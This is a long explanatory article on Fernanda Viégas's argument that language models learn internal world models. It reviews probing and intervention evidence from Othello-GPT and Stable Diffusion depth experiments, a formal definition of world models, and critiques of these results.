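# Fernanda Viégas's position that language models build internal world models

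## What Viégas claims and what she means by a world model

Fernanda Viégas is a professor of computer science at Harvard and a principal scientist at Google, where she and her longtime collaborator Martin Wattenberg co-founded the People + AI Research initiative, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *How Do AI Chatbots See Us?* (2025). She became known for her work in data visualisation, and in recent years she has argued that a neural network trained only to continue sequences can develop a structured model of whatever those sequences describe. The rival view is that language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are "stochastic parrots". Emily Bender and three co-authors coined the phrase in 2021 for systems that string words together by probability, without reference to meaning.

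### From next-word prediction to interventions

A language model is a neural network, a program with a great many adjustable numbers. It takes in a stretch of text and gives each possible next word a probability. During training, a computer repeatedly compares these probabilities with the word that came next in example text, and adjusts the numbers slightly so that this word scores higher next time. In a talk at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute on 8 November 2023, Viégas showed the probabilities a Google model gave for the word after "To be or not to be, that is the". "Question" got about 57 percent and the runners-up around 3 percent, according to Coconote's *Lecture Notes*, an automatic transcript of the talk.

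A model can do well using surface statistics, meaning correlations among the words in the training text that don't reflect the process that produced the text. Another of Viégas's test sentences began "Cancun is located in the country of". A model could complete it using some knowledge of geography, or simply because "Cancun" and "Mexico" often appear together. The answer is the same either way, so finding out which the model used requires examining the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

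The activations at any given stage form a long list of numbers, and one can treat that list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Directions in this space sometimes have meaning. In the talk, Viégas explained that the step from "Rome" to "Italy" points roughly the same way as the step from "Paris" to "France".

Researchers search for such directions with probes, which are small classifiers or regressors trained to predict a chosen property from the activations. To find a direction for wealth, for example, they collect texts associated with being rich and texts associated with being poor, record the activations for each, and fit a flat surface that separates the two groups. The direction for wealth crosses this surface from the poor side to the rich side. Such a probe is linear, meaning that it uses only a weighted sum of the activations. This simplicity matters because an elaborate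 probe might compute the property itself, and researchers would then learn little about the network from the probe's success.

A working probe shows that the information is in the network's activations, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers intervene by changing the activations partway through a computation and checking whether the output changes as the supposed representation predicts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe a classic case from 2017. Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose activation tracked how favourable the review was. The network produced positive text when they held that activation at one and negative text when they held it at zero.

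### Autocomplete with something inside

Viégas agrees with her opponents about how language models are trained. Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* reports her view that the models are essentially "fancy autocomplete", and she reminded her Radcliffe audience that their only task is to predict the next word. In *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, the slides for an October 2024 talk, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) asked "Are language models just modeling language?" and answered "Yes, and…". She disputes what her opponents infer from the task about how the models perform it. Training rewards good predictions however the network arrives at them. A network could store which words tend to follow which, or it could compute something about the situation the words describe and predict from that. One of her examples gives a salary of 120K and a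 bonus of 12K and leaves the total blank. That sum might have appeared in a model's training text, but no network could store every such pair, and a procedure for addition would cover them all.

At Radcliffe, Viégas described a "heated debate" between two camps. One thinks the models memorise surface statistics, and the other thinks they "can glimpse something about the structure of the world", a line The Harvard Crimson (2023) also quoted. She clearly leaned towards the second camp, though cautiously. Harvard Magazine quotes her as concluding that "it seems that these systems have internalized some notion of our world". The Crimson's version of this remark begins with "if", but the transcript supports "it seems".

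Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) gave the fullest statement six months before that talk, in *The System Model and the User Model*. They proposed what they called the world model hypothesis, which says that the important aspects of how a network behaves trace back to "an underlying interpretable model of some element of its world". A model is interpretable if a person can make sense of it. They believed this mainly because people who look for interpretable representations often find them. Their examples were neurons in vision networks that respond to curves or floppy ears, probes that recover grammatical structure from language models, a network that learned the multiplication laws of mathematical groups by treating the group elements as matrices, and their own lab's model of the board game Othello.

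Viégas told the Radcliffe audience that nothing guarantees a meaningful direction in such a space, so finding one at all is "not a given". Two years later she, Li and Wattenberg stressed that, with enough activations to combine, some weighted sum will probably match some simple feature of the world even if the network never uses that sum. The two remarks are compatible, but the later one means that a successful probe is rather weak evidence until somebody has intervened on the activations.

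The 2023 essay is heavily hedged. Viégas and Wattenberg called the opposite view "certainly plausible" and wrote that they did not regard the issue as settled. They described their wider argument as "tentative and untested", and they had not yet found specific evidence of a model of the user in any large system. They also did not think a chatbot's outward behaviour could decide the matter. Weaver (2025) recounts in *Inside the Black Box* that their interest began when ChatGPT addressed Viégas in Portuguese as a man, then switched to feminine forms once she suggested wearing a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg granted that this "doubtless reflects the statistics of the training data", and that even a giant Markov chain, essentially a table of what tends to follow what, could do the same.

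They also offered a weaker version of the hypothesis. The strong form ties the important aspects of a network's behaviour to an interpretable model, while the weak form requires only that the network contain some world models, or just some functions of its activations, that have a general effect on what it does. They thought a typical network may well "combine interpretable models with a set of inscrutable memorized statistics". Someone who believes that a language model is mostly memorised statistics could therefore accept the weak form without changing their mind about much, and evidence for the weak form is not yet evidence for the strong one.

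The weak form is enough for what Viégas and Wattenberg wanted to build. They proposed that chatbots should have dashboards, as cars and ovens do, to show the state of the system's model of itself and of its user model. In *AI Dashboard Design*, a workshop talk of December 2024, Viégas defined the user model as an internal representation of the person the chatbot is talking with. A driver can use a fuel gauge without understanding the engine. Similarly, displaying the age a chatbot has inferred for its user requires only one readable quantity that affects the answers, even if the rest of the network can't be interpreted. The lab has since built a prototype called TalkTuner on Meta's LLaMA model. Weaver reports that when its makers took it to a workshop in 2025, participants objected that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight. That objection applies even to the weak form, because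 the dashboard still has to measure the right thing.

*Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), an April 2025 article in the National Academy of Engineering's magazine *The Bridge*, restates the hypothesis in almost the same words but a somewhat more confident tone. It keeps the reference to memorised statistics and the concession that the opposite view is "certainly plausible", but drops the phrase "tentative and untested" and the remark that the issue was unsettled. It also says that ChatGPT "appears to have" a model of gender in every language, which Viégas and Wattenberg had introduced with "speculate" in 2023.

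The article also replaces the essay's examples of Othello and group multiplication with newer evidence. It cites sparse autoencoders, a technique that searches automatically for interpretable combinations of activations, and steering experiments, in which researchers use internal representations to control what a model produces. Viégas and Wattenberg write that in many cases such representations are "causal", and they cite their own lab's work on chatbots. The omission of Othello is not evidence of a retraction, since the article is shorter than the essay and the slides of October 2024 still mention the game. Because the new material is mostly about reading and adjusting individual features, it makes the weak form of the claim more credible but does little to support the strong form.

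### A definition that experiments can test

Neither text gives a test for what counts as a world model, and Melanie Mitchell notes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that the term has no single agreed definition. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested that the mind carries small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. According to Quanta Magazine, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on the idea by the late 1980s, declaring that "the world is its own best model", and machine learning later revived it. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, a world model usually also covers the effects of actions, and engineers often build it in deliberately.

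Li, Viégas and Wattenberg wrote their July 2025 paper because they had watched heated arguments in which it was unclear what anyone was arguing about. Their definition starts with a world W, which can be anything from a living room to a set of number pairs. An observation function α turns the state of the world into data X, and the network f turns the data into outputs Y. Cut the network at a middle stage and call the space of activations there Z, so that f₁ leads from X to Z and f₂ from Z to Y. A world model is then a space M, ideally much simpler than the world, together with two functions: φ₁, which describes the world in terms of M, and g, which reads M off the activations. They must satisfy

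φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

where the small circle means that the function on its right comes first. In words, describing the world directly gives the same result as observing it, running the first half of the network and reading the activations.

An invented case shows how this works. A lift serves floors 0, 1 and 2 and starts at 0. Somebody presses "up" or "down" twice, and a press that would take the lift below 0 or above 2 does nothing. A network receives only the two presses, coded as +1 and −1. It must output 1 if one more press of "up" would move the lift, and 0 if it wouldn't. Suppose the middle stage has two activations, a and b:

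| Presses | Floor | a | b | a − b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up, up | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| up, down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| down, up | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| down, down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here M is the floor number, φ₁ amounts to checking where the lift is, and g is a − b. The two agree in every row.

The equation alone is too easy to satisfy, because if g could be any function, one could call any result a world model. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. For g, that often means linear functions, such as a − b. For φ₁, the world may be too messy for mathematics, so they use descriptions a person can readily understand, which in practice means asking human labellers. They admit that this is vague.

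Next, the world model must be *learned*, meaning that no equally simple function could compute it directly from the input. In a building with no top or bottom, where every press moves the lift, the floor would be the sum of the two presses, so a probe that found it inside the network would have found something already in the data. With three floors, no weighted sum of the presses gives the floor, even with a constant added. The first and last rows of the table together contain one "up" and one "down" in each position, and so do the middle two, so any such sum must give both pairs the same total. But the floors add up to 2 in one pair and 1 in the other. The network must therefore have done some of the computation.

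This condition raises problems for Viégas's own earlier examples. Li and colleagues point out that counts of which words appear together already contain a rough linear model of relations such as country and capital, the relation she had used at Radcliffe to explain directions. She had also said there that models arrange countries and cities into something like a map of the world. In 2025 she and her co-authors considered a similar finding by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark and judged that more work was needed to show that the map is learned. The two camps in the Radcliffe talk therefore look less opposed, because word statistics can themselves be a crude model of the world. Li and colleagues suggest using a check from earlier work on probes, in which researchers replace the first half of the network with a random function and see whether the same sort of probe still succeeds.

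A world model must also be *emergent*. Li and colleagues use the word to mean that no simple function could recover the model from the network's output, not that the model appears suddenly. If a simple function could do this, the task itself would have forced the network to represent the model. The lift network meets this condition because floors 0 and 1 both give the output 1. It would fail if it also had to output whether "down" would move the lift, because the floor would then equal 1, minus the "up" answer, plus the "down" answer.

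None of this shows that the network uses the floor. Li and colleagues call a world model *causally complete* if its value alone determines the output, so that some function φ₂ satisfies φ₂ ∘ g = f₂. The lift network's model is complete if the network's last stage returns 0 when a − b is 2 and 1 when it is less. Suppose a second network has an extra activation c, which is 1 after "up, up" and 0 otherwise, and outputs 1 − c. It gives the same four answers, and a − b still matches the floor, but the network has only memorised one pattern of presses. An intervention distinguishes the two networks. If a is raised from 2 to 3 after "down, up", the reading moves from floor 1 to floor 2. The first network's output drops to 0, as it should, while the second's stays at 1. Li and colleagues advise testing the equation on activations that real inputs don't produce, because it holds for both networks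 on the four real inputs.

They think it unlikely that anyone will find a complete world model inside ChatGPT. A merely *causal* world model has to determine only some aspect of the output, as long as that aspect varies. Their example is the sentiment neuron, which controls the tone of the text but doesn't determine the next character. However, a 2019 paper by Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest raised doubts about the neuron's role in prediction. Li and colleagues mention these doubts but set the matter aside as unclear. Viégas and Wattenberg had cited the same paper as support in 2023.

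World models can also be *local*, meaning they hold for only some states of the world. A chatbot might correctly track which floor a lift is on in a story but have no comparable model for a recipe. Li and colleagues speculate that local models are the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems. This is considerably weaker than the strong form of the claim from 2023, which had no such restriction.

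Real networks rarely satisfy any of these equations exactly, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation, and how good it must be depends on context. Suppose that on longer lift logs a probe named the right floor 80 times in 100, where guessing would get 40. They would regard this as reasonable evidence that the network does more than memorise superficial statistics, since the result is well above chance, though well short of perfect. A world model could explain part of the network's behaviour and assorted rules of thumb the rest, and they suspect that many networks are like this.

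Performance is not one of the criteria. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table, but Li and colleagues see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. They also avoid the word "understands" because they think that asking whether a network "understands" its input is likely to cause misunderstandings. Viégas and Wattenberg wrote in 2023 that their talk of a system's model of itself was not meant to imply that the system is conscious. The largest omission, which is deliberate, is the effects of actions. The definition covers only the current state of a world and leaves those effects for later work, so the lift network could meet every condition above and still be unable to work out where three more presses would take the lift.

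## The Othello experiment: a board inside a model that saw only moves

In 2023, Viégas and Wattenberg cited evidence from their own lab, an experiment with the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model only on lists of Othello moves and then looked inside it for a representation of the board. Kenneth Li was the first author, and his five co-authors included Viégas and Wattenberg. The team chose Othello because it is simpler than chess but still has far too many possible games for a network to memorise. A short program can also work out the true board after any list of moves, so the researchers could check the network against it.

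### Sixty words and no board

Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if the new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose an unbroken line of opposing discs along a row, column or diagonal. The enclosed discs then change colour.

In the layout Li and colleagues used, Black starts on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4. Suppose Black plays E3. This encloses the white disc on E4 between E3 and E5, so E4 turns black. White replies with D3, which encloses D4 between D3 and D5, so D4 turns white. The list "E3, D3" shows which squares the players have filled, but a reader has to work through the moves to find out who holds D4.

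The network, Othello-GPT, is an eight-layer version of the GPT design behind many chatbots. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill. Its weights started as random numbers, and nothing in its input showed that C4 is next to B4. It trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, only to predict the next move and not to win.

On games it had not trained on, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of the game tree that opens with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. The copy's error rate was only 0.02 percent, although all the test sequences were new to it. Some boards from the missing games can also arise through other orders of moves, but the network received only moves,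 so memorised sequences can't explain the result.

### Reading the board and changing it

In *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, published in The Gradient, Kenneth Li compares the network to a crow outside a window that hears two friends call out their Othello moves and starts calling legal moves of its own. The friends then find the current position laid out in birdseed on the windowsill. When one of them rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position. Looking for the seeds stands for probing the network, and rearranging them stands for intervening on it.

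Li and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to label it black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47 percent of the time. Linear probes never got their error below 20 percent. That is only slightly better than the 23.5 percent expected from guessing the colour of each occupied square at random, since the list of moves directly shows which squares are occupied. Probes with one extra layer of computation had an error of just 1.7 percent at the network's best layer. The same kind of probe had an error of about 26 percent on a network with random weights, so the probe alone can't explain the low error.

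Li and colleagues then adjusted the network's activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, repeated this at each later layer, and let the network finish its prediction. If the edited board had nine legal moves, for example, they compared those with the network's nine most probable moves and counted both wrong inclusions and omissions. Measured against the edited board's legal moves, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit to the activations and 0.12 with it. Because the two lists are equally long, every wrong inclusion comes with an omission, so at least 94% of test positions must have had no errors.

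A second set of 1,000 tests used boards that no legal game can produce, such as ones with two separate blocks of discs. Errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards matter most in the argument against surface statistics. If a real sequence of moves leads to the altered board, the edit might have just pushed the network into a state it associates with such sequences. No legal sequence leads to an unreachable board, so the network could get the legal moves right only by working from the altered squares.

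Li and colleagues also flipped discs one at a time to see how much each affected a particular prediction. In the network trained on random games, the discs that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. This is further evidence that the network uses the board in roughly the way the rules require.

### Why "black" and "white" were the wrong labels

The 2022 paper concluded that the board representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". That fit poorly with Viégas's description of representations as directions in her talks, and it left some suspicion that the more complex probes were computing part of the board themselves. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the problem was labelling discs as black or white. The network instead codes them as belonging to the player whose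 turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

The two moves from the earlier example show why this defeated a linear probe. Write +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours":

| After the move | Next to play | D4 | Code for D4 | E5 | Code for E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | White | black | −1 | black | −1 |
| D3 | Black | white | −1 | black | +1 |

When the disc on D4 changes colour, its code stays the same. The code for the disc on E5 flips even though that disc keeps its colour. If we probe for colour along this direction, we find black discs at both ends.

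Adding information about whose turn it is doesn't help a linear probe. Let the turn be +1 for Black and −1 for White. A disc is black when its code and the turn have the same sign, and white when the signs differ. Written as (code, turn), the two black cases are (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and the two white cases are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). Each colour's two cases add up to (0, 0), so any weighted sum has the same total for both colours, just as in the lift example, and can't be higher for both black cases than for both white ones. A probe with an extra layer can in effect multiply the two numbers, which gives the colour.

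With the new labels, linear probes were right for 99.6 percent of squares at the best layer, while linear probes for colour stayed at about 75 percent. Editing also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the relevant direction to the activations at every layer, and errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had just flipped, and subtracting it cut errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

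### The choice of what to look for

A sceptic can object that the researchers found a board because they went looking for one. Li acknowledges in The Gradient that his team already knew the form of the board and the rules, and he leaves open whether one could recover them from the network without that knowledge. Nanda and colleagues treat their discovery as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white had seemed the obvious labels. Wattenberg contributed an analogy to their paper, in which a network that computes gravity has a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear one of distance squared, depending on which quantity one regards as natural.

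The objection somewhat weakens the evidence from probes, but it weakens the evidence from interventions much less. A researcher can choose the labels, but that choice doesn't explain why the network's predictions follow the rules on an impossible board. The experiment also gets some support from the fact that linear probes failed to find the code the researchers expected but found one they had not thought of, which suggests that such probes don't simply find whatever researchers look for. The remaining problem is that nobody knows what else the network represents. This matters little in Othello, where the board and the player to move determine the legal moves, but it matters more in a system whose world nobody can fully describe.

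Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried to avoid probes. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, they failed between 2.8 and 6.2 percent of the time. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a rotation that would align one model's activations with another's, without specifying in advance which activations belonged together. The similarities ranged from 72.6 to 97.2 percent.

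Yuan and Søgaard regard this as considerably stronger evidence than the earlier work. It is good evidence that more than one network can learn to predict legal moves, but weaker evidence that the networks share a representation of the board. The models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and their top predictions on random games were still illegal between 24 and 38 percent of the time. What two models have in common may also be something other than a board. In the examples they plotted, the square whose representation was closest to the predicted move's was next to it on the board, which suggests some spatial structure. But they changed no activations, so the causal evidence still comes from the original network.

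### A board made of local rules

Finding a board inside the network does not explain how the network computes it. Researchers who analyzed Othello-GPT in 2024 found many small rules, each tied to one part of the board, rather than a compact procedure that plays through the game. Their best guess was that the network is a "bag of heuristics". For example, one neuron in the second layer responds when a player has just filled A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the readings for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule doesn't apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board, and it is sometimes wrong, so later layers have to correct it.

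The same researchers found neurons that respond to the disc patterns that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such patterns, and for about three quarters of them, three of the later layers contained a neuron that detected the pattern almost perfectly. Other neurons mostly track how far the game has gone, which helps because some moves, for example to corner squares, are rarely legal early on. The researchers could not rule out that a compact algorithm exists alongside these neurons.

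The interventions that used unreachable boards rule out memorised sequences as the explanation, but given these findings, they don't show that the network has a general understanding of Othello. A board that no game can produce still consists of ordinary lines of discs, so a rule that checks one line at a time would work on it.

The model still has a board state, even if it computes that state with heuristics. Rules in the early layers write to it, the pattern neurons read from it, and changing it changes the predictions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's later definition requires only such an intermediate state, not an elegant way of computing it. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board move by move would take one layer per move, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight, so a collection of local rules may be close to the best it can do. Whether this counts as a "world model" depends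 on whether the term covers only the stored state or also the procedure that computes it.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the thirtieth move on, the network often has all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where it has the full board right, and that this becomes more common towards the end of the game. This finding is harder to reconcile with the idea that the network first computes the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. One possible reason is that empty squares are more likely to be legal as the board fills up, so a simpler rule may be enough. The network's internal board still has an effect at that stage, since editing it after move 30 cut errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suspect that several circuits operate in parallel, or that early layers produce a rough estimate which later layers refine using the board.

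In the definition paper of July 2025, Li and colleagues accept this. They write that Othello-GPT has an internal world model but also uses "a variety of brittle heuristics", and they suspect many networks have the same kind of mixture. So even in the lab's best example, where the board has only 64 squares, the world model does not determine everything the network does.

### Does the network play one consistent game?

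In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the game implied by a network's predictions instead of examining its activations. They argue that legal next moves are a poor guide, because two different boards can allow the same next move and differ in what they allow only several moves later. They therefore compared longer continuations. If two openings lead to the same board, the network should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, it should accept a continuation only after an opening that makes it legal.

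They ran these tests on the two networks that Li and colleagues trained in 2022, one on random games and the other on about 110,000 games from human championships. A "detour" in the table means the experimenters replaced the network's move with a random legal one.

| Measure | Random games | Championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal top predictions | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Lowest error of the board probes | 1.7% | 9.4% |
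| Same board, same continuations | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Different boards: share of the network's distinctions that are correct | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Different boards: share of the true distinctions that the network makes | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Games legal throughout, with detours on 10% of moves | 97% | 5% |

The network central to Viégas's argument passes the test almost perfectly. The network trained on championship games fails badly, even though 95 percent of its top predictions are legal moves and a probe can recover most of the board from its activations.

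Part of this failure may come from the scoring. Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted only if the network gives it a probability above 1 percent, and a network that imitates experts will give many legal but poor moves less than that. A pair of openings also fails the same-board test if even one of 30 sampled continuations doesn't match. The detour results are harder to attribute to scoring, because the network itself produced illegal moves. It did so in a third of its games when only 1 percent of moves were detours.

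The comparison doesn't show whether the cause is the kind of games or their number, since the championship set was less than a hundredth the size of the other. Figures from Yuan and Søgaard suggest that the kind matters. Models they trained from scratch on the full championship set made illegal predictions 3.6 to 5.7 percent of the time on championship games. With 200,000 random games, the range was 13.6 to 21.2 percent. Human games cover a narrower range of positions, so a network can probably predict them fairly well with a poorer model of the board. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to extend the Othello result to chatbots, because chatbots learn from text that people wrote for their own purposes.

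Some of the same researchers tried a different test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). They trained new networks on Othello, then briefly trained each one further on 100 positions in which every distinct board had a random label, 0 or 1. A network that generalises by board should then give the same label to any two move sequences that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to different boards. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on Othello, the same type of network as Othello-GPT, did no better than an untrained transformer on the first measure (0.703 against 0.708) and worse on the second (0.624 against 0.843).

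Vafa and colleagues found that their networks tended to treat two boards as alike when both allowed the same next moves. When they trained one network to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions contained mistakes but often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. They write that the network recovers "enough of" the board for its task.

However, random labels are an odd test. A network that represents the board square by square should represent two boards that differ in one disc similarly, and this test penalises that similarity. Earlier training on Othello helped a great deal on tasks where the squares matter. The trained transformer correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for the untrained one. On whether Black had more discs in the top or the bottom half, the trained transformer was right 96.5 percent of the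 time and the untrained one 85.5 percent.

Li and colleagues distinguish their approach from behavioural tests like those of 2024, but they write that the crucial question is often whether good performance will carry over beyond the test data. A detour is a simple way to test that. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (February 2026) proposes a stricter behavioural standard, under which a model is sound only if its chosen move is valid after every valid sequence. Othello-GPT would fail this standard because 0.01 percent of its predictions are illegal, but a network can evidently fail it and still contain a board that controls nearly all its moves.

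## The depth map inside an image generator

The second experiment Viégas cites examined Stable Diffusion, which turns a text prompt into a picture. It is a much messier system than Othello-GPT, and millions of people were already using it. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) looked inside it for a representation of how near or far things are.

### From noise to a picture

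Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. One of its networks, the autoencoder, compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers called a latent and can turn a latent back into a picture. A second network, the denoiser, learns to predict random noise added to the latents of real pictures. To make a new picture, the program starts from a latent of pure noise. At each step, the denoiser predicts the noise, guided by the prompt, and the program removes part of it. After 15 steps in this experiment, the autoencoder turns the latent into a picture. Training therefore rewards the denoiser only for its predictions about flat pictures, much as Othello-GPT's training rewarded only predictions of the next move. Yet the results usually look like views of solid scenes. Chen and colleagues chose version 1.4 because, unlike the next version, it was trained without explicit depth information.

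In their October 2024 slides, Viégas and Wattenberg offered two explanations of how an image generator turns the prompt "An old red car" into a picture. The network might rely on "superficial correlations between pixels", or it might model the scene in three dimensions and render the image from that model. Many other explanations fall between these two. For example, the network could first determine the picture's layout, including which areas belong to the car and which look close, without having a three-dimensional model that it could render from another angle.

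### Reading depth and foreground

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures, each from a different prompt. A network called MiDaS estimated the depth at every pixel, and another, TRACER, marked the most eye-catching object. The researchers then discarded sexual and violent images, visibly corrupted ones (about 10 percent), pictures without depth such as black-and-white comic art, and those where TRACER found no object. That left 617 pictures, 246 for training the probes and 371 for testing them.

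The slides describe one probe per pixel that gives a distance in metres. The paper used a simpler probe, with a single set of weights at each layer and step that turned the activations at any position in the picture into a depth value. Sharing the weights gives better evidence, because separate probes could do fairly well by learning that the bottom of a picture is usually closer than the top. The depth values were also relative, because MiDaS estimates inverse distance, which is larger for nearer things, and gives no units. A similar linear probe classified each position as object or background.

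Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of probe on a denoiser with random weights and on the autoencoder. They scored the object probe with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their areas. When the regions are the same size, this is the fraction of each region that overlaps the other.

| Activations from | Step | Object overlap (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
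|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoiser | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Denoiser with random weights | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

When the researchers later shifted depth maps by about a fifth of the picture's width and height, the median error against the originals was 1.02. The probes on the random network and the autoencoder's early activations did hardly better than these shifted maps, while the error for the denoiser's probe was about half as large.

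Most of the improvement came in the first five steps. In one example, the probe could outline the main object at step 2, and in another it recovered the layout of a hotel room by step 5. At that stage, a person sees mostly noise in the decoded picture. MiDaS couldn't recover that layout from the partly denoised pictures until step 11.

### Moving the object

To test whether the denoiser uses this information, Chen and colleagues shifted the mask that marks the object by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, in a picture 512 pixels wide. They adjusted the denoiser's activations until the probe's output matched the shifted mask, then let generation continue with the same prompt and starting noise. They made these adjustments in the layers of the network's second half during the first five steps, and tried five shifts for each of the 371 test pictures.

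The object usually moved, which it should not have done if the mask had no effect on the denoiser. The median overlap between the shifted mask and the object was 0.69 in the new picture, compared with 0.46 in the original picture. The original picture's overlap is well above zero because a large object still covers much of its old area after a shift. Shifting the whole depth map during the first three steps cut the median depth error from 1.02 to 0.63.

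The edits provide evidence that the representation affects the picture, which the probes could not. The experiment compares edited pictures only with unedited ones, not with pictures given an equally large edit in an unrelated direction. This isn't a serious gap, because a random disturbance would be unlikely to put an object in a chosen place. A more important limit is that the edits often work only partly. An overlap of 0.69 is far from the near-perfect control that editing the board representation gave in Othello.

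In a smaller demonstration, the researchers copied an object's depth map to another part of the scene and set it further back. A second object appeared there, sometimes blurred or smaller. The researchers had already shrunk the object in the depth map they imposed, so the network may have drawn it smaller by following that outline rather than by applying perspective. They edited these maps by hand and didn't measure the effect across the dataset.

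Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, reached similar conclusions about the same version of Stable Diffusion with a different method. They used sparse autoencoders to find combinations of activations that correspond to objects, and could predict from the first of 50 steps roughly where each object would end up. They could make apples appear in one quarter of the picture by strengthening the combination for "apple" there and suppressing it elsewhere. Moving objects this way worked only in the early steps. Edits in the middle steps could still change the style, and edits in the final steps changed only fine texture. The agreement between the two methods makes it less likely that the mask result depends on one particular probe.

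### Does the denoiser know more than it shows?

The depth labels are estimates, and an invented scene has no real distances to measure. Strictly, the probes show that the denoiser's activations agree with MiDaS's estimates, and the success of the edits was also measured with MiDaS and TRACER. Chen and colleagues removed corrupted pictures partly because external networks have trouble with them. That is reasonable, but it means the results come from pictures that already looked fairly coherent.

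The early appearance of depth is also weaker evidence than it seems. At every step, a diffusion model in effect produces an estimate of the finished output, computed from its activations and the noisy input. MiDaS and TRACER had to work from the noisy picture instead, and had been trained on natural images. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, ran a fair comparison in models that generate human movement, testing probes of the activations against equally well-tuned readouts of the model's own estimate. A fifth of the way through, the probes could read the final motion's balance and flight, but the readouts did as well, and adding a layer's activations improved their scores by at most 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The clear exception was how fast a jumping body falls, where the activations added about 0.08 early on, an advantage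 that later faded. Ghorbani did not test images, but the result is a good reason not to conclude from the noisy pictures that Stable Diffusion holds geometry its own estimate lacks.

The autoencoder's poor scores suggest that the depth map is learned, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's 2025 definition requires, and not already present in the input. But a linear probe can miss information that is only slightly harder to extract. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), Esmati, Nath and colleagues found that linear probes on the best of three video generators could tell physically possible from impossible videos with about 81 percent accuracy, while probes on the compressed videos that the generators take as input were at chance. Ghorbani then measured the size of the change between frames of the compressed videos, ignoring its sign. With this measure, a linear probe could pick the possible video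 in 78 percent of pairs in one benchmark. It was right about only 62 percent of single videos, so the generators' processing may still help, but their input already contained some of the information.

None of this undermines the mask intervention, which doesn't depend on whether the information was hidden or where it came from.

### A layout or a scene?

A depth map gives the distance from one viewpoint to each visible point, so it contains nothing about the back of the car or what stands behind it. The mask contains even less, and the slides call it "2.5-D". The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the denoiser models a scene and renders it or works directly on the picture's layout.

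Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, built a simple world where they could compare these possibilities. Two discs move across a plane, and a network that is shown them only as a strip of 128 pixels must predict the next strip. A linear probe recovered the discs' positions and velocities with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The researchers then changed the activations so that the probe placed a disc somewhere else, and scored the new prediction from −1 (the old strip) to +1 (the strip with the disc moved). The method scored −0.10 here, compared with +0.82 in Othello. In a version with only five pixels, another editing method's score rose from −0.10 to +0.60 when the probe described a disc's appearance in the strip instead of its position on the plane. Their explanation is that the network shifts recent strips and gradually refines a rendering of the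 next one, without keeping track of the discs in space.

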